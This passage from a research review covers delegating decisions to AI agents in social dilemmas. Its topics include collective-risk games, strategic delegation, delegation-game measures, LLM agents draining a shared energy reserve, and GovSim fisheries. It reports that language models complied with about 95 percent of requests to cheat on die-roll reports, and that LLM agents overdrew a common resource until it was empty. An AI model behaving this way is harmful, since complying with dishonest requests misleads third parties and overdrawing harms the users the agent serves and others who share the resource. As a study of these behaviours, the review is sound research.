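Delegators and direct players also reacted differently to failure. Delegators whose group had missed the target contributed more in the second game, while those whose group had succeeded contributed less. Among direct players, groups that had failed contributed less in the second game than groups that had succeeded. Terrucha and colleagues conclude that delegation helps to sustain cooperation after a setback. That may be true, but only seven of the direct-play groups had failed the first game. Delegators could also see between games how the other members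 had programmed their agents, while direct players had no similar information. Someone who sees that a low contributor's agent would have contributed more in a different group has less reason to resent its owner. A fairer comparison would give direct players a similar account of each other's intentions.

### Accuracy and precision

The study's title refers to the distinction engineers make between accuracy and precision. Attempts are accurate if their average is close to the target, and precise if they are close to one another. The delegating groups were often accurate, but their totals varied widely between groups.

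In this game, a group gets nothing for coming close to the target, so it is of limited use for groups to hit the target only on average. Suppose four groups pay in 68, 76, 84 and 92. Their average is exactly the target of 80, but two of them fail. If they had paid in 80, 80, 82 and 82, all four would have succeeded while contributing almost the same amount in total. Whenever totals are spread evenly around the target, about half the groups fall short, as happened among the delegating groups with five options.

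Sensible agents can miss the target without anybody intending it. For example, four people who can each pay 0, 2 or 4 per round might all program their agents to match the others' average from the previous round, rounded to the nearest option. Three agents start by paying 2, and the fourth starts at 0 because its owner is cautious. From the second round on, all four pay 2, and the account ends at 78, which is 2 short. If these people had been playing directly, any one of them could have noticed the gap and paid 4 instead of 2 in the last round. Each of the three who had paid 2 throughout would have had good reason to do so, because paying the extra 2 leaves 18 for certain, while letting the group fail leaves an even chance of 20.

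The agents' responses depended on the others' last contributions and on the size of the account, but the table did not include the round number. So an owner could tell an agent to pay more once the account held 60, but not to pay more because the game was about to end.

Near misses are particularly expensive when the risk is 50 percent. Members who each pay about 20 and fail have an even chance of keeping their other 20, so they end up with 10 on average. If half of all groups succeed and half narrowly miss, people earn about 15 on average, a quarter less than the 20 they would average if everyone paid nothing. The delegators' willingness to contribute therefore probably cost them money in the version with five options.

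Groups can reduce the risk of falling short by aiming above the target. If their totals follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 12, aiming for 92 instead of 80 raises the success rate from 50 to 84 percent and requires another 3 units from each member. Grid operators hold spare capacity for the same reason. The delegating groups with three options averaged 91.78 in the first game, a margin of about this size, but gave it up in the second. Terrucha and colleagues correctly describe this as a gain in accuracy, but because totals varied so widely, the lower average also left more groups at risk of falling short.

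The two collective-risk experiments therefore differ on whether delegation makes groups more successful. Terrucha and colleagues mention the differences in risk and group size as possible reasons, along with the number of options. How well people do when playing directly also matters. In the earlier experiment, two thirds of the groups playing directly reached the target, which left room for delegation to improve the result. In the later one, with five options, 91 percent reached it, so giving up the ability to adjust during play could hardly have helped.

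### Why delegators might give more

Both research teams see delegation as a form of commitment. A person playing directly may begin generously, then stop after seeing others contribute little. By contrast, a delegator decides before seeing what others do and cannot change the decision during the game. A model in *Committing to the wrong artificial delegate in a collective-risk dilemma* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2024) supports the idea that committing to an imperfect agent can be better than making mistakes in direct play.

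Another explanation is that delegators worry less about betrayal. People dislike losing money to a cheat more than losing it to bad luck, and an agent may distance delegators from the other players. Terrucha and colleagues add that people who plan ahead may be calmer than people who react round by round.

These explanations are hard to tell apart because the experiments changed several things at once. Delegators planned in advance, gave up control during the game and acted through software. An earlier experiment by Celso de Melo and colleagues, which Fernández Domingos and colleagues describe, partly separates these factors. People who programmed an agent behaved more fairly than people who interacted directly, but so did people who stated in advance what they would do in each situation. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from planning ahead and may not require software.

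According to these explanations, being unable to correct an agent during play helps the group by stopping people from withdrawing in anger, but harms it by stopping them from making up a small shortfall. An agent that could raise its contributions near the end but not lower them would keep much of the benefit and avoid the harm, but neither experiment tested such an agent.

### Delegation and dishonesty

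Other experiments have found that delegation can make people behave worse. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, paid participants according to the die rolls they reported, from one cent for a 1 to six cents for a 6. Participants could report higher numbers than they had seen. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others delegated the reporting to a simple program in one of three ways.

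| How people reported the die rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reporting themselves | 95% |
| Writing a rule for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Choosing example data to train the program | about 50% |
| Setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

The results were nearly the same whether delegation was compulsory or voluntary. Köbis and colleagues had expected the training data and the dial to encourage cheating, because both methods let a person ask for profit without explicitly telling the agent to lie. They were surprised that honesty also fell when people wrote explicit rules.

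When people gave instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter said they had asked for some cheating. In the die-roll task, they did not clearly ask for more cheating from a machine than from a human assistant. Machines and human assistants differed more in how often they complied. Across this task and a similar task about declaring income for tax, human assistants carried out only about 25 to 40 percent of requests for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models from 2023 and 2024 carried out about 95 percent of such requests in the die-roll task and 60 percent in the tax task.

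These findings are compatible with the collective-risk experiments, because cheating on a die roll does not endanger a target that the cheater also depends on. But they show that how people give instructions can matter a lot. Fernández Domingos and Terrucha had people choose a fixed agent or fill in its responses, so a principal who wanted to free-ride generally had to choose low contributions openly. A household energy agent with a slider between comfort and savings is closer to the dial, because its owner can ask for savings without considering whether they come at the neighbours' expense.

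Terrucha and Nils Köbis have since begun a joint programme, planned for 3,200 participants, that compares direct play with play through several kinds of agents in four games. RC Trust (2026), the German research centre where they work, reported the first results in July. Delegation increased giving in the Dictator Game, where one person divides some money and the other has no say. It reduced cooperation in three related games, the Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt and Snowdrift. The Prisoner's Dilemma has the same structure as the two skippers' choice about how much to catch.

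This pattern fits poorly with the idea that delegation works by reducing fear of betrayal. That fear should matter most in the three games where cooperation fell, because the other player can let you down, and not at all in the Dictator Game, where the other player does nothing. The announcement gives no effect sizes, and none of the four games has a collective target. Still, the results make it harder to assume that delegators' generosity in the collective-risk dilemma carries over to other shared-resource problems.

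### Facing someone else's agent

Delegation can also change how the other people in a game behave. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025), ChatGPT made some players' decisions in five two-player games. The players it replaced still received the money, so treating the AI badly still harmed a person. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 49 percent of people cooperated when ChatGPT decided for their partner, compared with 56 percent when the partner decided. Trust and coordination also fell. Letting people personalise ChatGPT's choices by answering questions about their preferences did not prevent these declines, but there was no decline when players didn't know whether they faced a person or the AI.

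People in a German experiment contributed less when others in their group might be using AI. Atella-Suri and Kube (2026), in *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, gave each member of a group of four 20 tokens to keep or contribute. Each contributed token paid 0.4 to every member, so the group gained and the contributor lost. People who could not use AI contributed 9.53 tokens on average when nobody else could use it, and 7.39 when they knew that some other members might. In a second game, the return depended on the lowest effort in the group, and people's effort fell from 12.62 to 10.4 hours out of a notional 20. The researchers had expected effort to rise in this game because they assumed AI advice would help people see the benefit of everyone choosing a high effort.

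Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Normative Equivalence in human—AI Cooperation*, found no significant effect of an AI label in a similar contribution game. Each group had three people and one program, which the researchers told some groups was a human and others was an AI. Over ten rounds, people responded to what the group had contributed. With 236 participants, the study could rule out only effects larger than about 4 tokens out of 100.

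Experience with the group may explain part of the difference, because Atella-Suri and Kube's participants decided only once and relied on their expectations. But repetition did not remove the penalty in an experiment by Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*. They put 2,234 people in groups of three to divide 12 points, which any two members could do without the third. All the players were human, but some were labelled as AI to the others. In mixed groups, the labelled players earned about 18 percent less per round, and the gap changed little over ten rounds. The gap was similar whether the instructions described the AI as acting for a human (£0.148 per round) or as independent (£0.160).

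The games also differ in whether people can single out the AI. In the bargaining game, a player can offer the supposed AI less and give the points to somebody else. In Mutzner and colleagues' game, anyone who contributes less to hurt the AI also hurts the other two people. A household's agent on a local cable is closer to this second case, since neighbours cannot direct congestion at one home. Open negotiation over charging slots would be closer to the bargaining game, and a household might do worse in it just because others knew that an agent represented it.

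### Who keeps control

Most people in these experiments would rather decide for themselves. In Fernández Domingos and colleagues' study, most delegators said they would play directly next time, although people who had configured their own agent were more willing to delegate again. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that unequal earnings among delegators may explain their reluctance. In Köbis and colleagues' experiments with written instructions, 74 percent preferred to do the task themselves in future. In the first results from Terrucha and Köbis's programme, people were more likely to delegate again when delegating had earned them more than direct play.

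In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of using the same language model in a three-player trading game. An "advisor" recommended a move, a "coach" commented on the player's own plan, and a "delegate" acted without asking. Players could use or ignore the help on each turn. Of 243 participants, 44 percent preferred the advisor and 19 percent the delegate. But groups with access to the delegate captured the largest share of the possible gains from trade, about 8 percentage points more than the 54 percent that people without AI captured in an earlier study. This difference lost statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons. Groups with the advisor did no better than people without AI.

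Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to human interference. Players with an advisor often changed or ignored its proposals and went back to cautious, even-looking swaps that created less value. In the five-option version of Terrucha and colleagues' experiment, however, groups of people who could adjust their contributions during play reached the target more often than groups with agents that nobody could adjust. Intervention seems to help when people can see something the agent does not account for, such as a small shortfall in the last round. It does harm when owners overrule, out of habit, an agent that is better at the task. Zhu and colleagues propose giving owners a short window in which to veto an agent's move, which might make delegation more acceptable to them. But a veto would not be enough in a group about to miss its target, because someone has to contribute more.

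## Why control of one's own agent does not settle the joint outcome

An owner who can program, correct and overrule an agent still controls only one of the choices that decide what happens to a shared resource. Other people's agents make the rest, and they may react to the owner's instructions. Economists studied this problem in companies, where owners delegate to managers, long before anyone delegated to AI.

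### Giving an agent a different goal on purpose

Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that committing to a course of action can be an advantage, because others then have to adapt to it. Hiring a delegate with a fixed goal is one way to commit. John Vickers applied the idea to firms in 1985, and Fershtman and Judd worked out what instructions competing owners would give in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987). In their model, owners care only about profit but can reward their managers for a mix of profit and sales. The managers learn each other's contracts and then decide how much to produce.

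Suppose two firms make the same product at a cost of $20 a unit, and the price is $80 minus the number of units they produce together. Rewarding a manager for sales amounts to telling the manager to ignore part of the cost. The table applies Fershtman and Judd's formulas to a contract under which the manager counts only 40 percent of the cost, the contract both owners choose in equilibrium. The table lists Firm A's profit first.

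| | B's manager maximises profit | B's manager favours sales |
|---|---|---|
| **A's manager maximises profit** | 400, 400 | 256, 448 |
| **A's manager favours sales** | 448, 256 | 288, 288 |

If only A's manager favours sales, B's manager expects A to produce more and cuts production from 20 units to 16 to protect the price. A's owner gains 48 from having a manager who does not maximise profit. But B's owner has the same incentive, and when both appoint managers who favour sales, each owner earns 288 instead of 400. The owners face a social dilemma over which agent to appoint, although their customers benefit because the price falls from $40 to $32.

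The advantage depends on the other side knowing about the contract. If A's owner changed the manager's goal in secret, B's manager would keep producing 20 units and A's profit would fall to 364. Fershtman and Judd therefore expect owners to want their managers' incentives to be known. A household that sets its energy agent privately on a phone gets no such advantage, because neighbours' agents cannot react to a setting hidden from them.

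The direction of the effect depends on how firms compete. When firms sell somewhat different products and choose prices rather than quantities, owners do best by discouraging sales. Each manager then charges more, the rival does the same, and both firms gain at their customers' expense. In the quantity model, the distortion shrinks as the number of firms grows.

Visible contracts can also support cooperation. In *Observable Contracts*, Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) showed that when everyone knows the delegates' contracts, any Pareto-optimal outcome can become the only equilibrium. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. The owners in the table miss such an outcome because they can only weigh their own profit against their own sales. Even with a wider choice of contracts, principals may disagree about which Pareto-optimal outcome to aim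 for.

### Agreements that leave the dispute open

Principals who can sign binding agreements can still fail to reach a deal if they disagree about what would happen without one. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or drive straight on. If each expects the other to swerve, neither will agree to toss a coin to decide who gives way. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, propose that the principals leave this dispute unresolved and jointly replace the game with a better one.

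In one example, a driver who dares while the other swerves gets 5, and the other gets 1. Both get 3 if both swerve and −9 if both dare. A replacement game turns every payoff v into 0.5v + 2.5, so each driver gets −2 instead of −9 in a crash, and a driver who swerves alone gets 3 instead of 1, while one who dares alone still gets 5. The order of the payoffs stays the same, so each agent has the same reasons to dare or swerve as before. Whatever the agents choose, neither principal ends up worse off than under the same choices in the original game.

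This requires joint commitments that principals cannot break and, in this example, side payments. It also assumes that agents play the new game as they would have played the old one. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing payments made such improvements possible much more often in randomly generated games. Two companies negotiating over a charging site could sign such an agreement, but thousands of anonymous households on one network could hardly do so.

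### Delegation games

In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) distinguish the ways delegation can go wrong. A delegation game has one set of choices and two sets of payoffs, one describing the agents' goals and the other what the principals get. Each principal has exactly one agent and leaves every decision to it. Four measures, each running from 0 to 1, describe how well the delegation works.

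| Measure | What it captures | Meaning of a score of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Individual alignment | 1 minus half the distance between the agent's payoffs and its principal's, on a common scale | Agent and principal rank all outcomes alike |
| Individual capability | How far the agent gets from its worst towards its best reply to the others' choices | The agent always gives a best reply |
| Collective alignment | 1 minus the average distance between each agent's payoffs and those of the group, with more weight on agents that have more at stake | All agents rank outcomes alike |
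| Collective capability | For fully capable agents, the share they close of the gap between the worst equilibrium and the best total | The agents reach the best total |

The two individual measures describe control, and the two collective ones describe cooperation. Principals can have perfect control of their agents and still get a terrible result. Suppose each principal gets 99 if both agents hold back and 1 if neither does. If only one agent holds back, its principal gets 0 and the other gets 100. As with the two skippers, taking freely is always better for one's own side. Here it gains that side only 1 and reduces the other principal's payoff by 99. Two loyal and capable agents will therefore both take freely, leaving their principals with 1 each.

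This is the only equilibrium, and Sourbut and colleagues show that the loss can be arbitrarily close to the full range of possible payoffs. The loss grows as the private gain from taking freely shrinks, because an agent that cares only about its own principal will take freely for even a tiny gain, and making the agents more obedient would not change that.

Near-agreement between the agents does not guarantee a good joint outcome either. Sourbut and colleagues use the Traveller's Dilemma, in which two people claim compensation for identical lost suitcases. In a common version, each claims a whole number of dollars from $2 to $100. The airline pays both the lower claim, then moves $2 from the person who claimed more to the person who claimed less. Their payoffs never differ by more than $4, so their interests are almost the same. But if one claims $100, the other does best to claim $99 and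 collect $101. The best reply to $99 is $98, and so on down to $2, so the only equilibrium is for both to claim $2. With more possible claims, collective alignment gets closer to 1, but the principals still lose nearly everything they could have had.

### Two households with obedient agents

In the appliance game described earlier, with an inconvenience p of 0.5, individual alignment and individual capability are both 1 if each agent minimises its own household's cost. Both appliances then run at the popular hour, at a total cost of 2, although 1.5 was possible. Collective capability is therefore 0, and collective alignment is about 0.41 using the scaling from Sourbut and colleagues' experiments.

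One remedy is to have both agents minimise the total cost instead. This raises collective alignment to 1 but lowers individual alignment to about 0.69, because each agent will now accept a cost to its own household for the neighbour's sake. The agents still need a way to choose between two equally good plans, which differ in which household moves. If they choose independently and follow the same strategy, each moves only one time in eight at equilibrium, because the total cost would be 5 if both moved. The total cost then averages 1.94, hardly better than 2.

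A turn-taking rule would lower the total to 1.5 and raise collective capability to 1. Even agents with purely selfish goals can sustain turn-taking if they are patient enough. Mohammadi and colleagues' simulated homes failed to coordinate despite a common reward, which fits this analysis, although those agents also had to learn their behaviour.

Observing an agent on its own does not reveal how well it works with others. A manufacturer that tests its charging software in one home therefore learns little about how a whole street of these chargers will behave. Sourbut and colleagues make this point in general terms. When they estimated the four measures from samples of play, they found capabilities much harder to infer than alignment.

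Even if each principal has perfect control of their agent and the agents have perfect collective capability, the result is guaranteed only to be Pareto-optimal for the principals. For example, if one household's agent counts costs in cents and another's counts them in dollars, two agents that jointly maximise the sum of their scores will give the first household's costs a hundred times as much weight. Somebody has to decide how much each principal's interests count, or the weights may be set accidentally by the choice of units.

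Sourbut and colleagues do not model how principals respond to each other's choice of agent, which is the main subject of older work on strategic delegation. In the example of the two firms, an owner gains by deliberately giving the manager a goal different from the owner's own, so low individual alignment does not necessarily mean that a principal has lost control. A principal may also misdescribe its goals to its own agent. Dube (2026) proves in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* that doing so benefits the principal exactly when an honest description would not lead the agent to the best action available to it.

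### When a few providers advise everyone

Many principals may use agents from the same few companies. *Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) models this as a game between the providers. Many people meet at random to play an underlying game, and each follows the instructions of one provider. Each provider chooses instructions that maximise its clients' total payoff. It knows each client's role, such as buyer or seller, but not who advises the people that client meets.

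Shaki and colleagues prove that if each provider advises people in only one role, the possible outcomes of a single round are exactly the mixed Nash equilibria of the underlying game, in which players may choose at random. A provider that advises only buyers cannot influence the sellers, and its clients never play against each other, so it can do no better than give each buyer the advice that suits that buyer. It can imitate random choice by giving different instructions to different fractions of its clients.

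The result no longer holds when a provider advises people in several roles, because it has a reason to stop its clients from harming one another. Shaki and colleagues describe a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player −2 and mutual defection gives each −4. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 0, and the cooperator gets −5. Independent players would all defect and get −4. If one provider advises 90 percent of people in each role and another advises the remaining 10 percent, the large provider tells its clients to cooperate, since they mostly meet each other, and the small provider tells its clients to defect. The large provider's clients average −2.3 and the small provider's average −0.4.

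Everyone is better off than with independent agents, but the large provider's clients would do even better by switching to its rival. Shaki and colleagues hold market shares fixed. With a 70–30 split, the same calculation gives −2.9 and −1.2, so the large provider's clients would still gain by leaving, even though both groups are worse off than before. This is the same free-riding problem as in partial adoption, with companies in place of individual adopters.

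A large market share can help or hurt a provider's clients, depending on the game. In a game that rewards players for matching the majority, the larger provider's clients do better. In another, only groups of exactly four win a prize, and a medium-sized provider does best because it controls four players.

Shared advice is likely to matter in household energy, because neighbours who want the same hour may well use the same provider. In the appliance game, a provider that advised both households would move one of them away from the popular hour to reduce the total cost. That household would be following advice against its own interest that day, and whether it was treated fairly would depend on how the provider chose who moved. The provider must also deliberately give its clients different instructions, because agents that merely run on the same model and receive the same prompt may all pick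 the same hour.

### Repeated play between providers

Many more outcomes are possible when providers interact repeatedly. Shaki and colleagues prove a folk theorem showing that sufficiently patient providers can sustain any achievable set of payoffs that gives each provider more than the others could limit it to. "Sustain" here means that no provider could gain more than a small amount by deviating.

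It is hard to work out who deviated. If slightly too many households run their dryers at six, any provider with clients among them could be responsible, and punishing the wrong one would undermine the arrangement. In Shaki and colleagues' construction, providers come under review one at a time. The provider under review visibly departs from the plan as a test, at random moments that it keeps secret. If a different provider is cheating often enough to profit, some of its cheating will probably coincide with a test. The combined departure is then larger than the reviewed provider could have caused alone, so that provider is cleared and the review moves on. If departures are instead too frequent for the tests to explain, the others punish the provider under review for a fixed period.

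The proof assumes that clients always obey and that providers know each other's market shares and can observe exactly how many people took each action. It shows that cooperation is possible, but gives little reason to expect companies to build such a scheme. The same method could also sustain high prices among providers that advise sellers. Shaki and colleagues present their work as forward-looking, since developers now typically optimise language models to help each user individually rather than to maximise all users' total payoff.

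### Delegates that nobody uses

Principals also choose from a changing list of agents. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets*, studied what happens when the list grows, using 80,100 simulated games in which 13 language models bargained, traded or tried to persuade each other. In their analysis, two people each pick a model to represent them, and a regulator sets the rules, such as whether the models may exchange messages. The regulator aims for either fairness or efficiency and expects the two people to reach an equilibrium.

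In one bargaining example with four available models, the best rules gave Alice 0.49 and Bob 0.50, with a fairness score of 1.00. Once a fifth model was available, keeping those rules would have lowered fairness to 0.976, because Alice would have used it. The regulator therefore switched to rules with a score of 0.990. Neither side used the fifth model under the new rules, but because it was available, Alice got 0.52 and Bob got 0.46.

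Shapira and colleagues call this the Poisoned Apple effect. They simulated more than 50,000 releases for each type of game and regulatory goal. Among the releases that helped one side and hurt the other, up to roughly three in ten were due to this effect, depending on the type of game and the goal. After 43 to 53 percent of all releases, the old rules were no longer the best ones.

Letting the regulator ban one model made the effect more common, raising its share from 25.0 to 40.6 percent in bargaining with a fairness goal. Releasing a new model could then change both the best rules and the best model to ban, which was not necessarily the new one. The share eventually fell as the regulator was allowed to ban more models, because fewer unused models were left to influence its choice.

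These figures describe two-party games using models from 2024 and early 2025, and nobody in the data released a model strategically. The payoff estimates are also fairly rough. With 13 models on each side and 28 sets of rules, each estimate is based on an average of about 17 games, so chance may explain some of the switches. The analysis also assumes that the regulator can calculate the equilibrium under every set of rules and rewrites the rules after each release. A regulator that kept its rules fixed would avoid the Poisoned Apple effect by definition, but in the example it would have to accept a fairness score of 0.976 instead of 0.990.

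## Language-model agents drawing on a shared energy reserve

An agent that faithfully serves its principal in every round can still leave that principal worse off later if it helps deplete a shared stock. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested whether language-model agents avoid this in a simulation where four electricity users share an energy reserve.

### Four users and one reserve

Each of the four users is a prosumer, a customer who both produces and consumes electricity, and owns a 10 kWh battery. Each has a surplus of 7.25 kWh by day and needs 10 kWh at night, of which it can switch off up to 3 kWh. A user that stores its whole surplus is still 2.75 kWh short every night, so the four together are 11 kWh short.

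During the day phase, each agent divides its user's surplus between the private battery and the shared reserve, which also regrows. At night, the agent decides how much flexible demand to switch off, empties the private battery and can request the rest from the reserve. If total requests exceed the reserve, every agent gets the same fraction of its request. The utility grid covers any remaining shortfall with high-cost "fallback energy".

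The researchers told each agent to keep its own supply running throughout the run while limiting fallback energy and switched-off demand. They also told it that heavy use would lower the reserve's future capacity for everyone, but did not ask it to preserve the reserve or cooperate. The agents could not communicate. They saw their own meter readings and the current state of the reserve, but no record of earlier rounds or of what the others had drawn. They did not know that a run would end after 24 rounds.

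### Regrowth and demand

The reserve follows the logistic curve described earlier for fish, with growth rate r and capacity K. Regrowth therefore peaks at half of capacity, where it equals rK/4. K is initially 60 kWh, so regrowth peaks at 30 kWh, which is also the reserve's starting level. Heavy use gradually lowers K.

The demand-to-yield ratio, ρ, is the users' combined demand divided by peak regrowth. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues kept demand at 11 kWh and changed only r, which gave peak regrowths of 13.75, 11, 10 and 9.17 kWh and ratios of 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, respectively.

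When ρ is above 1, the users cannot take everything they want for long. At ρ = 1.2, they want 11 kWh a round, but a reserve kept near 30 kWh supplies only about 9 kWh. They have to do without roughly 2 kWh, or half a kilowatt-hour each, which is a sixth of what each can switch off. If they take all 11 kWh instead, the reserve falls below 30 kWh, regrowth slows and the shortfall grows every round.

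### What the agents did

All four agents in a run were copies of the same model, either Grok-4.3, GPT-5.4-mini or Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, and each model completed ten runs in every condition. The researchers measured how far the reserve closed below the level at which it regrows fastest, as a fraction of that level. They averaged this over the run and called it the reserve gap. A gap of 0 means the reserve never closed below that level, and a gap of 1 means it was always empty.

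| Model | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 1.0 | ρ = 1.1 | ρ = 1.2 | ρ = 1.2, more reasoning | ρ = 1.2, faster regrowth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 0 | 0.132 | 0.394 | 0.463 | 0.630 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0 | 0.005 | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.102 | 0.630 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.355 | 0.576 | 0.581 | 0.717 |

All three models maintained the reserve when demand was at or below peak regrowth and overdrew it when demand was higher. At ρ = 1.2, the reserve ran practically empty in 29 of 30 runs, on average in round 14 with Grok, 17 with Gemini and 20 with GPT. An empty reserve cannot regrow by itself, and the agents never put in enough energy to restore it.

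Fallback energy averaged 17 kWh per run with GPT, 28 with Grok and 40 with Gemini, compared with 7 or less at ρ = 1.0. At least 93 percent of it came in the second half of the run. The reserve also lost 5 to 7 kWh of capacity.

In the faster-regrowth condition, the researchers raised both the regrowth rate r and demand, keeping ρ at 1.2. The gaps grew, so slow recovery does not explain the depletion. Letting the models reason for longer helped Gemini greatly but made no significant difference to GPT or Grok, and even Gemini's reserve eventually fell below the level at which regrowth is fastest.

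The good results at 0.8 and 1.0 are weak evidence of restraint, because agents can take everything they need at those levels without doing harm. Grok's agents seem to have done the same at 1.2. Under the study's equations, four agents that request everything they need every night empty the reserve in round 14 and produce a gap of 0.58, which is almost exactly Grok's result. GPT's agents requested slightly less in the first half of the run, and their reserve lasted about five rounds longer.

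Grok's agents did save once the reserve was gone. The four users were still short 11 kWh a round, or more than 100 kWh over the remaining rounds, but used only 28 kWh of fallback energy, so their agents must have switched off most of the rest. In the study's benchmarks, a kilowatt-hour of fallback is twice as bad as one switched off. On that scale, saving late was roughly three times as bad for these users as giving up 2 kWh a round from the start would have been.

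### Was the depletion avoidable?

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared the runs with two calculations that the agents never saw. In the social-planner benchmark, one planner picks the policy for all four users that gives the group the best service over time. In the open-access benchmark, each user considers only its own service, and the calculation searches for an approximate Nash equilibrium. In both benchmarks, a policy is a set of fixed fractions, such as always switching off a tenth of flexible demand.

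The results depend on the discount factor. At 0.95, a loss ten rounds away counts for 60 percent of a loss now, and both benchmarks keep the reserve gap at zero in all four main conditions, so reasonably patient users would have preserved the reserve out of self-interest alone. At 0.90, the same loss counts for 35 percent. The planner still preserves the reserve, but self-interested users drain it, with gaps of 0.356 at ρ = 1.1 and 0.582 at ρ = 1.2. Because the models' gaps lie between these values and zero, the researchers describe them as behaving like impatient optimisers.

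The planner's result is convincing, since half a kilowatt-hour per user was enough. The claim about self-interest is less secure because users in the open-access benchmark cannot adjust their policy as the reserve falls, and the calculation stops once it finds no change that would improve a user's result by more than about 5 percent. A self-interested user with a more flexible strategy might still have drawn too much.

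Impatience is only one possible explanation. Grok's results match those of a rule that involves no planning. With faster regrowth, the open-access benchmark at 0.90 has a gap of 0.193, far below the models' 0.63 to 0.72, so no single discount factor fits both conditions. The researchers say that limited planning, a partial understanding of regrowth or a failure to coordinate could each produce the same pattern.

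The prompt may have contributed to a misunderstanding of how the reserve refills. It said that inflow is higher when the reserve has room and zero when it is full, which is accurate only while the reserve is more than half full, and it omitted that inflow shrinks again as the reserve runs low. The agents saw the expected inflow for the current round, but without a record of earlier rounds they could not notice it falling. An agent that took the description literally might have expected a low reserve to refill quickly.

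Two of the three models are small, cheap versions of their families, and the main runs used low reasoning effort. Every group contained copies of one model with one prompt, so the results do not cover communities whose members use different products. Unlike the reserve, a real battery can recharge from the next day's surplus even when it is empty. The experiment is therefore more informative about stocks that must be preserved to regrow than about community batteries.

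### GovSim and the value of talking

Experiments of this kind go back to GovSim, short for Governance of the Commons Simulation, which Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. Five agents fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose their catches, see what everyone caught and then talk. The remaining fish then double, up to that limit, but the fish population collapses if fewer than 5 tons are left. If the lake starts full, the group can take 50 tons a month indefinitely, or 10 tons per agent. Two other versions use the same mathematics for sheep on a pasture and factories on a river.

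GPT-4o did best of the 15 models, sustaining the resource for all 12 months in 53.3 percent of runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 46.7 percent and GPT-4 Turbo in 40 percent, while most of the smaller models exhausted it almost immediately. A replication, *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, largely reproduced these results, including the advantage of larger models.

Conversation reduced overuse even among the better models. When Piatti and colleagues removed the conversations, agents overused the resource by 22 percent more. In most conversations, the agents had agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable one. The agents sharing the energy reserve had no opportunity to discuss a limit.

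A single added sentence, telling agents that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount, also extended survival by four months on average. Piatti and colleagues call this universalization, after the moral question "What if everybody does that?" But the sentence also gave agents the sustainable limit, so some of the improvement may have come from their not having to calculate it.

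*Kant-Q* (2026) builds the same idea into the training of simple agents that use no language. They learn the action that would be best if every agent took it. In the GovSim fishery, each caught 120 tons over the year, the most the lake can sustain. Agents that learned separately from a shared team reward caught 113 tons on average, but some took much more than others.

Language-model agents that cannot communicate can also do better if they reason about the situation differently. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) removed communication from GovSim and ran all five agents on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. By default, the resource lasted 26.5 percent of the 12 rounds on average. Having agents predict what others would do raised this only to 32.2 percent, and one version of the method lowered it to 16.4 percent, because an agent that expects others to harvest has a reason to harvest first.

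The resource lasted 85.2 percent of the time when each agent first worked out whether the others were drawing on the same resource and whether the group had to divide it, then took its share. The instructions nearly gave away the solution by describing how to split a contested resource into shares. The method also relies on agents reasoning alike, so that they arrive at the same division. Yuan and colleagues note that agents with different reasoning styles may not. This could be a problem on a street where households buy from different manufacturers.

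Telling agents how they get along can change the outcome. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) told GovSim agents that they liked, trusted or followed one another, or the opposite. In three-agent groups, friendly relations produced clearly better results than hostile ones in 10 of 12 comparisons. But compared with mentioning no relations, friendly ones hardly affected GPT-4.1's results and sometimes worsened those of GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen-3-32B.

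### Norms and self-made laws

The fishers and farmers Ostrom studied made their own rules, and several researchers have let language-model agents do something similar. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), agents had to learn from experience how fishing and punishment affected them. Each round they could give up some of their own resources to punish another agent, see how well others were doing and vote on a norm written in ordinary words. A run ended when the fish stock collapsed or the first agent starved.

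Groups lasted an average of 16.2 rounds when Gupta and colleagues removed both the vote and the information about others' success, 17.6 rounds with only the information, and 27.1 with only the vote. Seeing who is doing well may not help much because the agent doing best in the short run is often the one taking too much. The vote worked much better for some models than for others. With only the vote, groups running on GPT-4o lasted 16.7 rounds, while groups running on the other models tested averaged 32.3.

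Too much restraint can also end a run. When fish regrew quickly, some initially altruistic groups of smaller models caught so little that members starved. DeepSeek-R1 raised its catch cautiously once the stock was stable and often reached the 50-round limit, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o typically lasted about 30 rounds.

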